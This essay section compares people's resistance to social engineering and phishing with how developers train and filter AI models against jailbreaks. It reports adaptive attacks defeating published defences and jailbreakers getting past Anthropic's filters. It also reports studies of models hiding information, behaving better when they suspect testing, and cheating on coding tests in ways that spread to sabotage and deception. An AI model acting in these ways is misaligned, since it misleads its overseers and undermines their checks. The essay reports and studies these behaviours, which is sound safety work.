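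In a second test the team telephoned 48 staff at the University of Twente, told them that their computers were sending out spam, and asked them to download a program to fix it. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with "Verify all requests". Bullée, Montoya and colleagues report in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* that 12 of 26 unwarned people installed the program, compared with 1 of 11 people warned a week earlier and 6 of 11 warned two weeks earlier.

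The groups were tiny. If the delay had no effect, an exact test gives about a 6% chance of a difference as large as the one between the two warned groups. The researchers also counted people who couldn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, so the groups were no longer the ones randomly assigned. It also means that everyone counted in the two-week group remembered the warning, yet half of them still did what the caller asked. They seem not to have connected the warning with the call.

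Few people expect to be fooled this easily. CREST's *Psychological manipulation* reports a survey of Dutch academics in which 3% said they would give a stranger their office key, and none said they would install software for an unexpected caller. People who think a warning doesn't apply to them have little reason to remember it.

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues studied this problem in 2002. They taught American students to tell real authorities in advertisements from fake ones, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. The lesson made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive and those with real ones more persuasive, and the effect carried over to new advertisements seen days later outside the laboratory. In their last experiment, some students first rated an advertisement with a fake authority and were then told that if they had found it at all convincing, they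 had been fooled. This produced the strongest resistance. The earlier lessons had worked without that step, so seeing that they can be fooled helps people learn but isn't necessary.

### Phishing drills

Many companies now use something like Sagarin's method on their whole staff. They send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks the link learns that the email was a test, gets advice, and sees directly that they can be fooled.

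Training employees with simulated phishing emails doesn't work very well. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, through eight months of these drills. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of people clicked on a notice about resetting a password, and about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital also required an annual course, but how recently employees had taken it was not significantly related to how often they failed.

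The main reason seems to be that people ignored the lesson. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may already have been more careful people. Those who completed several static pages failed more often, probably because the people who kept landing on those pages were more likely to fail anyway.

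An earlier study of about 14,000 employees, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) by Daniele Lain and colleagues, also found no benefit from training. In the group offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. According to a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), drills can leave employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues report that this study found a small improvement, but that emails merely threatening consequences for failing again worked just as well. The improvement may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

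These are the best-controlled trials, and they suggest the older literature was too optimistic. Koning and Bullee cite a meta-analysis of 19 studies of training against social engineering that found a medium effect overall, though about a third of the interventions had no effect or a harmful one. Demanding formats such as games worked better than reading a page. Ho and colleagues point out that lab volunteers spend minutes on material that employees close at once. Sagarin's students may have learned from being fooled because they were in an experiment, with nothing else competing for their attention.

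Someone who clicks on a phishing link is careless or deceived but does not usually break a moral norm. Phishing drills therefore provide evidence about how well people recognise manipulation, but little about what they do once they have recognised it.

### Ethics training in Iraq

Soldiers who mistreat civilians usually know that they are civilians, so training has to strengthen the norm or make it easier to act on. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated such training in an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, seven or eight months into a 15-month deployment to Iraq. In the winter of 2007–08, the brigade's leaders showed film clips and led discussions about how to treat non-combatants. The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, according to The Hospitalist.

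Three months later the researchers surveyed 421 randomly chosen soldiers anonymously and compared their answers with those of 397 soldiers from the same brigade before the training. The share who admitted to needlessly damaging private property had fallen from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian had risen from 36.0% to 58.9%. Of the trained soldiers, 97% said the training had made it clear how to behave.

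These are large changes for an hour and a half of discussion, but the design cannot show that the training caused them. The whole brigade took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and anything else that changed between the surveys could have produced the result. The sharp fall in violence in Iraq that winter is a serious alternative explanation, because Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat were the strongest predictor of misconduct. The surveys also relied on soldiers' reports about themselves, and the training could have made them less willing to admit misconduct, even anonymously.

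The rise in soldiers' willingness to report is the more interesting result. At My Lai, Gregory Olsen was ashamed of having stood by, and most of the men who refused to fire left the others to carry on. Training that makes it normal to speak up might do more than training that restates a rule everyone knows. But the soldiers were answering a hypothetical question, and Milgram's audiences and the Dutch academics were badly wrong when they predicted their own behavior. Even after the training, about two in five soldiers didn't say they would report a comrade.

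### How developers prepare models

Developers have tried several ways to make models harder to manipulate. The most direct is to collect or generate jailbreaks, pair each with a refusal and train the model on them. This resembles McGuire's method because the model is trained on each attack together with the right reply, although developers don't weaken the attacks first. It works against the attacks in the training data and often against similar ones. Ackerman and Panickssery used this approach to defend against many-shot jailbreaking.

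The evidence for such training usually comes from tests against attacks that existed before the defence did. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks tailored to each of twelve published defences, including some based on training and some on filters. Most of the defences had originally been reported to let almost nothing through. The new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Testing only old attacks doesn't show how a defence will handle new ones, just as sending staff the same phishing email every month doesn't show whether they would spot a different one.

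A second method teaches a model the rules themselves. OpenAI described its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model first sees a written safety policy along with a request, and reasons about how the policy applies. The developers then train a model on that reasoning without the policy in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they reward answers that another model, which can see the policy, judges to comply with it. In one test, the developers left encoded and foreign-language jailbreaks out of training, and the model still handled them well. Learning the reason for a refusal apparently helps a model refuse harmful requests in forms that weren't in its training.

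In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied the method to covert rule-breaking, such as a model hiding information from the people it works for. The rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, across a range of situations unlike those in training. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore be what Kelman called compliance, in which the models follow the rule only when they think they are observed.

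Reasoning also lets a model notice manipulation without having been trained on it. Meincke and colleagues found that the models in their 2026 persuasion trial sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. One wrote "The user is trying to butter me up" in response to flattery. Flattery was one of the least effective tactics in the trial, which fits the idea that noticing helps, but persuasion still raised compliance overall. Similarly, an employee may remember the leaflet and install the program anyway. Researchers could check whether naming the tactic protects a model by comparing its replies to the same message when its reasoning names the tactic and when it doesn't.

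The third method leaves the model as persuadable as before and adds separate filters. Early in 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters on examples that a model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One filter checked what the user wrote, and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing use rose by about 24%. In a public contest that February, four participants still got through all eight levels, one of them with a single jailbreak that worked on every level.

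A successor published in January 2026 evaluates each answer together with the question that led to it, because a harmless-looking answer can be dangerous in context. It runs a check that takes little computation on all conversations, and a heavier one only on those the first flags. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

A filter has the same advantage as a colleague who has not been on the phone with the caller. Like Thomas Simms when he took over the phone at Mount Washington, it assesses what is about to happen without having been drawn in step by step. But it cannot tell who is asking any more than the model can, so a false identity will fool it just as easily.

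### Inoculation prompting is something else

"Inoculation prompting" addresses a different problem from McGuire's method, despite the similar name. Two groups of researchers proposed it in October 2025 for cases where the training data contains bad behaviour that developers can't easily remove. For example, a model learning to write code may pass the tests by cheating, which the training then rewards. Developers therefore add an instruction during training that asks for the cheating. The model then learns to cheat when told to, rather than learning that it is the kind of model that cheats. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model, and the bad behaviour mostly doesn't appear.

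Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage and deception. When the training prompt told the models that cheating was acceptable in this setting, they cheated just as much, but their other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Similarly, a boxer learns to hit people in the ring without becoming violent elsewhere.

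The instruction changes what the model infers from its own behaviour during training. It doesn't warn the model about manipulators or show it how to answer them, and it gives no protection against a user who later tries to persuade it to misbehave. It may even make the model easier to persuade, because the model has practised misbehaving on request.

### Does protection carry over to new tricks?

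McGuire's inoculation method carried over best when the test closely resembled the lesson. His students read essays attacking a belief they had just practised defending, and the training worked as well against new objections as against familiar ones. Inoculation did much worse when people had to notice the manipulation for themselves, as in Wang and colleagues' feeds, on the telephone in Twente and in a hospital inbox. Most of these people could probably have spotted the trick if asked to look for it, but the habit of looking did not carry over from the training.

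Models have a version of this problem, since persuaded models often still registered the harm, and the purchasing assistants often corrected themselves when asked to double-check. Developers can have the model or a filter check the question before every reply, and the checks do not become less careful with repetition. Employers who want the same consistency from people have to build the check into the work, for instance with a system that will not reset a password until the help desk has called the employee back on a number already on file.

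Models don't forget a lesson after two weeks, but they face more persistent attackers. The Twente callers had one attempt at each person, while Nasr and colleagues could keep changing an attack until it worked. If they could have done the same with people who forgot each previous call, the leaflet would probably have failed within a day.

Extra suspicion has drawbacks in both people and models. Defensive training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and critics of the inoculation games say that players distrust true headlines. Researchers who report only how many attacks a defence stops cannot tell whether it has made the target more discerning or only more suspicious. Sharma and colleagues also reported the effect on ordinary requests, and Simchon and colleagues reported the effect on true news. The phishing studies would be more useful if they recorded how many genuine emails trained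 employees ignored.
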